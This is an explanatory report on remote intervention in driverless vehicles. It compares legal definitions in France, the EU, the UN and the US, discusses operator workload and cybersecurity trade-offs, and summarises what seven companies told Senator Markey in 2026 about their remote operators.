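# Remote intervention in automated vehicles: scope, operator workload and cybersecurity

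## What is remote intervention, and why do driverless vehicles use it?

Remote intervention is an action that an authorised person outside a driverless vehicle takes on its automated driving system while that system keeps driving. The person may approve a manoeuvre, interrupt one, change the route, or switch the system on or off. Companies that run robotaxis, shuttles and driverless trucks employ people in control centres to do this because the vehicles have no driver on board. French and EU law use the term "remote intervention", while most US companies say "remote assistance", which covers many but not all of the same actions.

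In a typical case, a robotaxi carrying a passenger reaches roadworks where a row of cones runs at an odd angle across the road, and its software cannot determine which lane is closed. The car stops and sends the control centre video and a plan for getting past. An employee there sees from the video that the left lane is open and approves the plan. The car checks the path again, lets a cyclist go by and pulls out around the cones. This example combines details from two American robotaxi companies. The cones appear in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The stop and the proposed plan appear in Motional's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), one of seven he obtained from companies in the field, and the cyclist appears in Waymo's letter from the same set.

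### The path of a request

The request comes from the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within the system's design limits. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides such a system into three stages: sense, plan and act. Sensors and perception software build a picture of the surroundings. Planning software chooses a behaviour, a path and the speed along it, and a controller turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. At the cones, the brakes and steering work, but the system has a problem with perception or planning, which a person at a desk can help with.

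The vehicle's modem sends the request over a mobile network, together with video and the ADS's 3D picture of nearby objects. Zoox, another robotaxi company, uses a private wireless network, according to its letter. The company's servers receive the data and pass the request to a free operator. Waymo's software selects an agent from a common pool, limited to those the company has certified for that type of request. The agent's workstation shows live feeds from the exterior cameras beside the 3D picture, and the agent can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent may only answer a question, such as which lane the cones close, or may name a lane for the car to use. In the hardest cases, the agent may propose a path.

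The reply travels back through servers, network and modem, and the ADS compares it with what the sensors show at that moment. Motional writes that its cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the agent has suggested. All seven companies told Senator Markey something similar, and much of their safety argument depends on it. Markey's office thinks a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on the claim.

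Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its display to the operator, or between a command and its arrival at the vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The operator's response takes longer. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", Waymo told Markey, and the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before any answer arrives. Outsiders cannot check the last claim because Waymo treats its request rates as confidential.

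A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and nearly 70 metres in five seconds. These distances largely determine which driving decisions a remote operator can usefully help make.

### Three time scales of driving

The dynamic driving task (DDT) is the real-time work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there and planning manoeuvres. It excludes choosing the destination. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper from the French transport ministry, quotes the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, which classifies the work of driving by how quickly each decision must be made.

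| Time scale | How fast | General examples | At the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational (part of the DDT) | Milliseconds | Steering to stay in lane, braking for a sudden hazard | Braking before the cones |
| Tactical (part of the DDT) | Seconds | Choosing a lane, accepting a gap, overtaking | Passing on the left once the cyclist has gone |
| Strategic (outside the DDT) | The trip | Scheduling, choosing destinations and waypoints | Taking another street altogether |

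Operational decisions leave no time for a message to reach a control centre and return, let alone for someone to think about it. Majstorović and colleagues point out that if a person steers and brakes remotely, safety depends heavily on latency and the stability of the mobile network. DGITM places remote intervention close to the tactical scale. Its example is an order to turn off the road before a hazard, given perhaps ten seconds ahead, or about a hundred metres at 30 to 50 km/h. Skipping a stop because no passenger wants it is a commercial decision, so it does not count as remote intervention.

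Tactical decisions are part of the DDT, and under the French and EU definitions the ADS is supposed to perform the whole DDT even while a person intervenes, which seems to leave no tactical decisions for the operator. DGITM addresses this by treating the operator's input as an "instruction" that the ADS takes into account and remains responsible for carrying out safely. This explanation works for an operator who approves a plan, but it is a little strained for one who draws the path.

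Four terms recur in this field, all of them under the umbrella of remote operation:

- Remote monitoring means watching a vehicle from elsewhere, with little or no power to act on it.
- Remote assistance means giving the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage.
- Remote intervention means acting on the ADS, for instance by approving a manoeuvre or ordering a stop, while the ADS keeps performing the DDT.
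- Remote driving means that a person elsewhere performs part or all of the DDT in real time.

The terms overlap. The approval at the cones is assistance in the American vocabulary and intervention in the French one.

Methods of remote intervention also differ in the stage of sense, plan and act at which the person comes in. In the simplest form of remote driving, the operator replaces the whole chain and works with a steering wheel and pedals. With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a map or camera image and the vehicle plans its own trajectory through them. In interactive path planning, the vehicle computes several paths and the operator picks one. Perception modification comes at an earlier stage. If the software treats a harmless object as an obstacle, for example, the operator draws a polygon around it and marks the area as free. Majstorović and colleagues note that picking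 a path from a list is less work than steering but requires perception and planning software good enough to produce the list. The vehicles that most need help may therefore be the least able to use the methods that are easier for the operator.

### Why a safe stop is not enough

Developers design an ADS to work within an operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions such as road type, weather and speed. When the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain, or a serious fault occurs, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stopped state called the minimal risk condition. According to the companies, losing contact with the control centre need not be dangerous in itself. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, writes that if nobody answers a request, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

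Andersson and Söderman (2024), in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, attribute the need for an operator to the conditions a vehicle meets outside its operational design domain (ODD). Stopping deals with those conditions only temporarily. It protects the passengers and whatever is in front of the car, but does much less for the people behind it.

Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, attempted a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting, stopped sideways in the road and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car's side to reach Waymo's specialists and got in after about 30 seconds. He then needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance found another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026)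 reports that Waymo put the episode at under three minutes and that police said it had no serious consequences. The car plainly needed a human decision, but the officer moved it from inside, and the remote staff only supported him. The ability to move the car remotely might have saved a minute, if someone looking at camera feeds could have judged the crowd well enough to use it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and stalled robotaxis blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. In a statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests had created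 a backlog and, in some cases, late replies. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation concerns the queue for human attention, which extra staff would shorten. It is harder to tell how much the loss of mobile coverage, which extra staff could not fix, added to the jam.

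Under the EU regulation, as DGITM quoted it in January 2024, a vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition may set off again only after confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone. This confirmation may come from the ADS's self-checks, from an operator on board or at a distance, or from a combination of these, so the regulation does not require a remote operator. A self-check seems well suited to a fault inside the vehicle, such as a sensor that has started working again. For a cause on the road, such as a police cordon, a person looking at the video may well be the better judge.

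Without remote staff, a company would have to send someone to the vehicle every time it met a situation it could not handle alone. A remote operator can respond faster than someone travelling by van and can serve many vehicles in a shift. In a note on the economics of automated transport, DGITM (2025) assumes that remote operators deal with the less critical of these events and field staff deal with the rest. Motional takes a similar approach. If its agents cannot resolve a situation remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send people to it.

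Vehicles may need less remote help as the software improves, and the kind of help they need has already changed. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, like the cones in the example. The share is now about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional's letter does not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show how far the overall demand for help has fallen. They do suggest that easy requests disappear first, and that operators will spend more of their time on situations nobody planned for.

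### What an added action costs

Remote operators' scope is the set of actions that their company permits and equips them to take. A company may want to widen that scope if its operators are useful, but each addition increases their workload and the cybersecurity risk of the connection to the vehicle.

Remote intervention places a workload on the operator, meaning the demands of the task relative to the operator's capacity. Cognitive load is the mental part of workload. Approving one path is light work on a quiet afternoon but not when five requests are waiting. Andersson and Söderman argue that operators' tasks should produce neither fatigue nor boredom, since both can lead to poor handling of a critical situation.

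Workload is closely related to situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what happens next. An operator helping the robotaxi at the roadworks would need to see the cones, work out which lane they close and expect the cyclist to come through. A driver builds up this knowledge over the whole journey, but a remote operator has to assemble it from screens in seconds. Majstorović and colleagues count the resulting reduction in awareness among the main difficulties of remote driving. Each additional action available to the operator may require knowledge of something else, such as the state of the doors or of a barrier down the road.

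Remote intervention enlarges a vehicle's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could enter a system or send it false data. These points include the modem, the network, the servers, the workstation and the operator's login. What an attacker could do after getting in depends a good deal on the scope of intervention. If operators can only suggest paths, an attacker using a stolen account can do no more than that. Aurora argues that neither its own staff nor an outsider can drive its trucks remotely, because the ADS accepts no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. This argument is persuasive for the assistance channel, provided that the software enforces the limit.

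DGITM argues that remote intervention should include actions on off-board equipment, the devices outside the vehicle on which the ADS or the operator relies, such as connected traffic lights and roadside cameras. It also warns, in one sentence and without figures, that multiplying these actions brings cognitive load for the operator and specific cybersecurity risks.

If a remote operator guiding a robotaxi around roadworks could also hold a connected traffic light at red to keep other cars back, the manoeuvre would probably be safer. But the operator would have a second system to understand and watch, and an attacker with a stolen login could control a light that other drivers use. For this and every other added action, the question is when the hazard it resolves is serious enough to justify the extra work for the operator and the added security risk.

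## Which actions count as remote intervention?

French law has the most direct definition. Decree 2021-873, which DGITM takes as its starting point, lists two groups of actions that an authorised person may take from outside the vehicle. The first group covers switching the ADS on or off, instructing it to perform, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre, and acknowledging a manoeuvre that it proposes, such as the robotaxi's path around the cones. The second covers instructing the navigation system to choose or change a route or the stopping points for passengers, for example to send the robotaxi down another street.

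The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type-approval, the procedure by which authorities certify a vehicle design for the market. The regulation has no definition of remote intervention. It defines a "remote intervention operator" instead: a person outside the vehicle who may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator from a distance, provided that it is safe to do so. Those tasks are:

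- activating, re-initialising or deactivating the ADS
- requesting a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirming a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle stands still
- asking the ADS, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, to move the stationary vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h
- selecting or changing the itinerary or stopping points
- helping passengers in certain identified situations

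The regulation adds that this operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle".

The French and EU lists differ in ways that affect the operator's work. An EU operator confirms a manoeuvre only at standstill, while the French decree has no such condition. Only the EU list includes helping passengers and the low-speed move. The low-speed move would have suited the Waymo car that stopped sideways in Austin, because an operator could have asked the ADS to move aside at walking pace, with the ADS still steering and braking. Driving such a vehicle with a handheld control is hardly remote, since DGITM notes that EU rules allow it only in direct sight and from within ten metres, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

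American companies mostly use the terms in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems for On-Road* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016. It defines remote assistance as information or advice, given in response to an event, that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip. This definition suits the cones example but fits an emergency poorly. An operator who sees smoke coming from a wheel and tells the car to stop is giving an order rather than advice, and the order ends the trip. The French decree does cover this order, as the interruption of a manoeuvre.

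The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, repeated the J3016 definition in a November 2023 best practice and added examples. A remote assistant may confirm or change a manoeuvre or trajectory, tell the ADS what an unknown object is, temporarily modify a driving policy, or temporarily close a zone after an emergency. The AVSC classifies starting the ADS before a vehicle enters service as dispatch, and helping passengers as customer support.

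| Action from outside the vehicle | French decree | EU regulation | SAE and AVSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | Remote intervention | Operator's task, at standstill | Remote assistance |
| Switching on the ADS at the start of service | Remote intervention | Operator's task | Dispatch |
| Planning the route of a trip | Remote intervention | Operator's task | Fleet operations |
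| Telling the ADS what an object is | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Remote assistance |
| Helping a passenger | Not mentioned | Operator's task | Customer support |
| Steering and braking | Not included | Forbidden | Remote driving |

According to Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act created the role of "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves within a licensed area. If such a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, reaches its limits or develops a fault, it goes to a minimal risk condition and informs the supervisor. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest a different one. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and may reject it if it would put someone at risk. The supervisor can also deactivate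 the vehicle. Continuous monitoring is generally not required.

Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads, under a separate ordinance limited to five years. A German control centre could therefore employ both technical supervisors and remote drivers, under different rules.

### What changed in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU regulation in March. Most of the amendment concerns automated valet parking. It leaves the operator's six tasks and the ban on driving unchanged but replaces the definitions of operational and tactical functions.

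The 2022 text distinguished operational from tactical functions by time scale, whereas the new text distinguishes them by content. An operational function controls the vehicle's motion through small changes in steering, braking and acceleration. A tactical function covers perceiving the surroundings and planning, deciding on and executing manoeuvres. DGITM relied on the 2022 wording when it placed remote intervention at a scale of seconds, so that part of its argument no longer has a legal basis.

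The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a global regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July gives the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do.

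The UN text does not define remote intervention. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal listed in *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* on GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of vehicle regulation documents. The proposal is for the second version to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a clarification suggested for the first version. Under it, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" would both mean support with tactical functions while the ADS keeps performing the entire DDT. This would replace a passage stating that the working group had not reached consensus on definitions. American terminology may also be changing, since GlobalAutoRegs lists "SAE J3016-2026" as a meeting topic.

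### A test inside the vehicle's software

The legal definitions describe what the operator does, whereas Shi and colleagues classify interventions by the stage at which the operator's input enters the vehicle's processing. They count input at the sense or plan stage as remote assistance and input at the act stage as driving.

In their main example, the operator has a steering wheel and pedals. A vehicle has detected something ahead, such as a shadow or a road marking, but cannot determine whether it is safe to drive over. The operator uses the wheel and pedals to show whether a driver would carry straight on or steer around it. The vehicle's software extracts the answer from these inputs and passes it to the ADS, which plans and drives the next few metres itself. This is not remote driving, because the operator's inputs do not control the vehicle directly. A mouse click that set the brakes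 directly would be remote driving.

This test matches the EU ban on driving better than a rule about equipment would, because the ban also depends on who performs the DDT. It also classifies the methods that Majstorović and colleagues described. Clicking waypoints or picking a path provides input to the plan stage, and marking an area as free provides input to the sense stage, so all three count as assistance. But an inspector couldn't apply the test by watching the operator, and would need to know how the vehicle's software works. A system that uses one neural network to go from camera images to steering commands may have no clear boundary between the stages.

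The test also doesn't measure how dangerous an action is. Suppose the ADS has stopped for an object and the operator marks the area as drivable. If this takes the vehicle outside its ODD, the ADS may ignore the object and can no longer avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues require continuous monitoring in that situation. The operator is still an assistant under their definition, but has to watch for collisions much as a driver would.

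The British standards body would probably classify this operator differently. Its vocabulary for automated vehicles (BSI, 2023) counts monitoring the road as remote driving if the purpose is to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. An operator who watches the car pass the object, ready to press the stop button, may well meet that definition without steering.

People also disagree about whether a remote assistant may classify an object. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) argue in a footnote to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that an assistant cannot pass a classification to the ADS under J3016, because classifying objects is part of the DDT and the ADS has to perform all of it. The AVSC, however, lists this action as an example of remote assistance. The AVSC's reading is more workable. Planning manoeuvres is also part of the DDT,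 so a rule against helping with any part of it would prevent assistants from approving a path.

The term "remote intervention" itself has a second meaning. Wolf and colleagues (2025) use it for cases in which the operator overrides the ADS without either assisting it or driving: releasing a vehicle to start or continue, ordering a safe stop, deactivating the ADS or the vehicle, or using its horn or lights. Approving a path around the cones is remote intervention in the French sense but not in this one. The 2026 paper, which Wolf co-wrote, has only two categories and counts deactivating a defective vehicle as assistance. The meaning of "remote operator" also varies. FAME's *Remote operator* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, reserves the term for a person who drives remotely.

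### Eleven families of functions

DGITM applied the legal definitions to eleven families of tasks that a control centre might perform. In principle, a task that involves no action on the ADS is a "related" task rather than remote intervention. DGITM presents the list as a first version, and several classifications depend on how the manufacturer has designed the vehicle.

| Function | Inside or outside remote intervention | Reason |
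|---|---|---|
| Commercial service: routes, stops, timetables | Outside, except for short-notice changes in response to a hazard or failure | A business decision does not respond to a problem that the ADS has met |
| Watching the road and enhancing perception | Outside, with restrictions | Watching is not an action on the ADS; changing its sensors should happen only at standstill |
| Changing the operating mode or ODD | Inside, if the design gives the operator a say | The action lies between activating the ADS and acknowledging a manoeuvre |
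| Monitoring the vehicle's condition | Outside | The ADS should detect its own faults |
| Cabin lights, temperature, doors | Outside, but the horn and signalling are inside | Signalling to other road users is part of the DDT; cabin functions are not |
| Automated loading and unloading | Depends on the design | Inside if the loading functions are part of the ADS or one command also triggers a manoeuvre |
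| Connectivity and off-board equipment | Inside in most cases | The equipment is part of the ADS, or the ADS uses it for a manoeuvre |
| Communicating with police and emergency services | Outside | They do not act on the ADS themselves |
| Communicating with managers of roads, car parks and transport hubs | Outside | The manager works the barrier or signal, not the operator |
| Communicating with passengers and helping them | Outside | The French decree does not mention it |
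| Recording actions and managing alerts | Outside, with some doubt | Changing the criteria for alerts is not a real-time command |

A related task can lead to remote intervention. If a police officer asks the control centre to clear a junction and the operator tells the ADS to turn off, the conversation with the officer is a related task and the instruction to the ADS is remote intervention. The officer has no part in the intervention, even though the officer's request prompted it.

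It is unclear whether handling alerts counts as remote intervention because the paper is slightly inconsistent. Its table excludes the whole family of actions that includes alert handling, but its text describes an operator's sorting of live alerts as closely linked to remote intervention, since the order of the alerts can affect which response the operator chooses.

### Rerouting, zooming and changing domain

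DGITM counts a change of route as remote intervention only if the operator makes it because of a hazard and at short notice. Rerouting a shuttle around a burning car can therefore count, while rerouting it to skip an empty bus stop does not, even though the operator may click the same buttons. DGITM excludes decisions made with more than about ten or twenty seconds' warning, but accepts that some cases in between need closer analysis. Rerouting because of a fire three streets away is such a case, since the reason is safety but the shuttle may be a minute or more from the fire.

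Neither condition appears in the EU list of tasks or in the decree, which covers any instruction to the navigation system to choose or modify a route. DGITM's reading is therefore narrower than both laws it interprets. The hazard condition is reasonable because it keeps ordinary fleet scheduling out of rules meant for safety. The time limit is harder to defend, especially now that the amended EU definitions no longer mention seconds.

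Zooming a camera is harder to classify if the ADS uses the same camera. An operator who zooms in on a bulky object may push a pedestrian at the edge of the picture out of the ADS's view. DGITM first reasons that this is remote intervention, because the operator has altered the ADS's perception while responding to a hazard. But the decree refers to instructions and acknowledgements for manoeuvres, not for perception. The ADS also has to keep performing the DDT during remote intervention, and the DDT includes monitoring the road.

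DGITM proposes letting the operator change the ADS's perception only while the vehicle is stationary and the ADS is inactive, for example after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The ADS would resume driving only once its sensors had returned to the settings it selects automatically. Under these conditions, zooming would not count as remote intervention, but approving a manoeuvre after seeing the enlarged picture would.

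A company could also give operators separate cameras, which they could turn and zoom at any time without affecting the ADS. According to a footnote in the paper, industry did not yet consider this enhanced monitoring operationally available. The restriction probably does more for safety than the classification, because preventing a moving vehicle from detecting a pedestrian is dangerous however the action is classified.

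A change of ODD is easier to classify. Some systems have different functions in different conditions, so a shuttle might turn left in clear weather but not in fog. The ADS should recognise the boundary between the two domains by itself. If its designers also require a person to approve the switch, or allow a person to order it, DGITM counts that person's decision as remote intervention. It would also count an order to move from normal to degraded operation. If the ADS switches and only notifies the control centre, the operator has taken no action to classify. The number of interventions in a service therefore depends partly on how often the designers require a person's approval.

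### Traffic lights and other off-board equipment

DGITM counts an action on off-board equipment as remote intervention if it meets either of two criteria. The first, from the EU approach, is that the equipment is part of the ADS. The second, from the French approach, is that the action takes place during a manoeuvre, or when the operator instructs the ADS to perform one or acknowledges one.

For example, a shuttle approaches a junction where the traffic light also transmits its colour by radio. The transmission indicates green, but the operator sees on video that the light is red and blocks the transmission so that the ADS relies on its own cameras. This is remote intervention because the shuttle is in the middle of a manoeuvre. Even outside a manoeuvre, it would be remote intervention if the manufacturer had included the transmission in the ADS. The action counts whether the operator notices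 the fault or the ADS detects it and asks for permission to disconnect.

Suppose the operator telephones the traffic control centre, and a controller there switches the light to red for the other cars. DGITM does not count this as remote intervention, because the operator has not acted on the ADS or its equipment. Holding the light at red from the operator's desk would count if it met one of the criteria, even though other drivers would see the same red light. The telephone call is slower, but it avoids adding a connection that an attacker could use.

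The EU criterion depends heavily on what the manufacturer declares. An application for type-approval under the European Commission's regulation includes a description of "vehicle-external functions", such as off-board infrastructure. Two manufacturers could use the same roadside camera and describe it differently. The French criterion limits the effect of this difference, since it covers both manufacturers' vehicles during a manoeuvre. But if an operator disconnects the camera while a shuttle waits at its terminus, with no manoeuvre under way or about to start, the declaration may determine whether the action counts as remote intervention.

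DGITM leaves room for an exception under the French approach. An action on a device need not count as remote intervention if a company can show that the device only duplicates what the ADS perceives for itself at the time of the manoeuvre. For automated parking, the EU has moved closer to treating off-board equipment as part of driving. The European Commission's 2026 amendment allows external infrastructure to help perform the DDT and requires manufacturers to ensure that any outside information the parking feature relies on is available, compatible and secure.

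DGITM considers remote intervention part of the ADS while it is active, so even switching the vehicle to another type of connection with the control centre counts as remote intervention. A connection fault that prevents the operator from sending instructions is serious enough to require a safety action. Unlike DGITM, proposed UN guidance on police instructions, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, lists remote intervention among the "non-ADS" strategies that a manufacturer may use to respond to an officer.

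DGITM's warning about cognitive load and cybersecurity comes at the end of this analysis. Classifying an action on a traffic light as remote intervention does not mean that a company ought to offer it. The warning concerns possible interventions, including ones that operators rarely use. Operators still have to learn and remember the controls for these, and the connection behind each control exists even when nobody is using it. No figures support the warning, so it is best read as a hypothesis that adding actions increases cognitive load and cybersecurity risk.

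### Legal consequences

In France, whether an action counts as remote intervention determines who may perform it. Under Ordinance 2021-443, only an authorised person who holds a driving licence for that category of vehicle may intervene remotely. An employee without a lorry licence could speak to the police about a driverless lorry but could not approve its next manoeuvre. Rules from August 2022 on the authorisation of remote operators distinguish the operator, who carries out interventions, from the supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures.

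Germany regulates the qualifications of technical supervisors by ordinance. In the United States, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) offers companies guidance on training and assessing remote assistants.

Classification also affects the record available after a crash. DGITM notes that EU rules require the event data recorder to store the ADS's requests to the remote intervention operator and the operator's requests or inputs in return. If an operator blocks a traffic light's data through the ADS, the recorder should therefore store that action. The rule does not appear to cover a telephone call to the traffic controller, so an investigator would have to look for the call in the control centre's own logs.

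The UN rules also leave a gap in reporting. The working group marked the guidance on reporting "N/A" for cases where a vehicle needed remote interaction to get through a situation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

If a transport system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the company must also include it in the safety demonstration, its case that the system is safe. EU assessments must include scenarios in which the remote connection fails, no operator is available or the operator makes an error. DGITM proposes sorting the scenarios by whether the vehicle is moving or has stopped, who asked for the intervention (the ADS, a passenger or the operator), and the type of hazard or failure behind it. Its grid has 20 combinations, including a passenger reporting a fire on a moving shuttle and an ADS that has stopped because of a technical fault.

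Companies have a reason to keep tasks outside the definition of remote intervention, because an action that meets it requires a licensed operator in France and an entry in the recorder, while a related task may require neither. A company might therefore leave a roadside camera out of its description of the ADS, although it would then be harder to rely on the camera when demonstrating safety.

### Duties that stay the same

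Operators may still have to handle tasks that a definition of remote intervention leaves out. DGITM, for example, classifies door opening as a related task, but if a vehicle's safety concept includes a remote intervention operator, EU rules require that the operator be able to open the power-operated service door remotely. The vehicle must also have an audiovisual link through which passengers can call the operator, and cameras that show the operator the vehicle's interior and surroundings. The operator therefore needs to know what is happening in the cabin as well as on the road, whether or not helping a passenger counts as remote intervention.

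French law also recognises safety tasks that are not remote intervention. DGITM states that the person who performs them need not be the licensed operator but must be authorised under the company's safety management system. The safety demonstration still covers these tasks and the conditions in which staff perform them.

The remaining question is which tasks a company can assign to different people. DGITM asks which information and controls a person would need at the same moment to react to danger, using a driver's reaction time of about one second as a guide. Two people sharing these for the same vehicle might make inconsistent decisions. It is easier to divide the work when each operator handles a separate vehicle.

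By this standard, reading the results of enhanced perception is very closely tied to remote intervention, even though DGITM proposes to exclude it from the definition. Loading tasks are the hardest to classify. A colleague could handle them if the vehicle is stationary, but in ordinary public transport the driver is responsible for passengers as they board and get off.

DGITM considers talking to passengers, police and road managers easier to separate, arguing that these conversations do not require a driver's reaction time and impose a different kind of cognitive load from driving. This is a plausible reason to give the calls to a second employee, but it does not show that one employee can handle both jobs, because a frightened passenger and a blocked junction may need attention at the same time.

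Whether an action counts as remote intervention can make little difference to the operator's task, as with the passenger's stop button on an automated shuttle. Under draft French rules that DGITM describes, pressing the button sends a request to the operator. A shuttle at a station, or just leaving one, stops immediately. Elsewhere it stops as soon as it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and after 30 seconds at the latest, unless the operator cancels the stop by acknowledging the request first. DGITM places communication with passengers outside remote intervention and says that automatic responses of this kind need close analysis. But cancelling a stop looks very much like interrupting a manoeuvre, which the decree counts as remote intervention. Under either classification, the operator has at most 30 seconds to identify the shuttle, look at the cabin and the road, and decide whether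 it should keep moving.

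## What do remote operators do in today's services?

Most of the public information about remote operators' work comes from one American investigation. On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In his letter to Waymo (2026) he asked 14 questions, including what operators may do, where they work, what licences they hold and how often they step in. The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March, and Markey's staff sent follow-up questions. His office published its findings on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

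The findings rest on the companies' own accounts, though Waymo's practices have had a partial outside check. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and, according to Waymo, confirmed that its practices follow the AVSC's guidance on remote assistance.

### What each company permits

The table combines the seven letters with one detail from Markey's report, Motional's exception on licences.

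| Company | What operators may do | Where they work | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck asks | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US licence, five years' driving history |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest alternatives | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the car to move or stop | Las Vegas | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability |
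| Nuro | "Limited, structured input"; no list of actions given | US; sites not named | US licence |
| Tesla | Advise; change the path or destination; nudge the car forward or back; lock or unlock doors; reboot systems; drive as a last resort | Austin; Palo Alto | US licence held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Answer questions, check the cabin, suggest paths; a specialist team may prompt a short move at 2 mph | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Driver's licence; a Philippine one for agents there |
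| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | US; sites not named | Valid licence; country not stated |

Remote operators' roles differ more between companies than the shared term "assistance" suggests. May Mobility's agents approve choices that could take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's agents may direct a car to stop at an emergency scene, which goes beyond advice. Motional says it does not use "remote assistance operators" and calls its service "remote vehicle assistance", although its agents do much the same work as other companies' agents.

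Some of this help has little to do with safety. In an example from Motional, an agent suggests two lane changes so that a car can pass a blocked pick-up area instead of waiting for traffic to clear. Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or dirty, which would probably be a related task under the French classification.

The companies also differ in who starts an exchange. Waymo's agents do not watch vehicles and only answer requests. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of requests from cars and riders and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, though the company writes that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS requests help. If a car misreads a scene and does not detect the error, an operator who acts only on request will not learn of it.

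Scope can also vary within a company. At Waymo, an agent's account gives access only to the features that agent is certified to use. A company can therefore restrict a risky new action to a few specialists, so that fewer agents need training for it and fewer stolen logins would give an attacker access to it.

### Moving a stopped car

Waymo and Tesla disagree most about what to do with a car that has stopped in a bad place and cannot get itself out.

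Waymo reserves these cases for its Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States who also deal with collisions, police and towing. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only this team could move a stopped vehicle. That must refer to a particular tool, since ordinary agents can also get a stationary car moving by suggesting a path. The tool lets an agent prompt a car that has stopped on a high-speed road to creep from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder, at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) and at fixed steering angles. Waymo wrote in February that nobody had used it outside training.

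Tesla gives its operators much more control. They can move a car a short distance forward or back, and they can drive it if everything else fails. An operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access, and the car will then go no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts a command. Tesla says that its cars "are not remotely driven under normal operations".

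Tesla allows remote driving because a remote driver can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Waymo avoids remote driving because it is far more sensitive to latency than remote advice is. Waymo says some American and Chinese competitors do use it, but for the Chinese companies the only evidence here is this passing remark by a rival.

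Both reasons are sound, and they conflict less than the companies' public positions do. A car at walking pace covers little ground during a delay, so latency matters less, and Waymo has built a low-speed tool of its own. The two companies differ mainly in the speed limit, the freedom to steer and the range of places where the operator may act. The Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin had stopped sideways during a U-turn, a situation that Waymo's description of its shoulder tool does not cover. Tesla's operators could in principle have driven such a car away.

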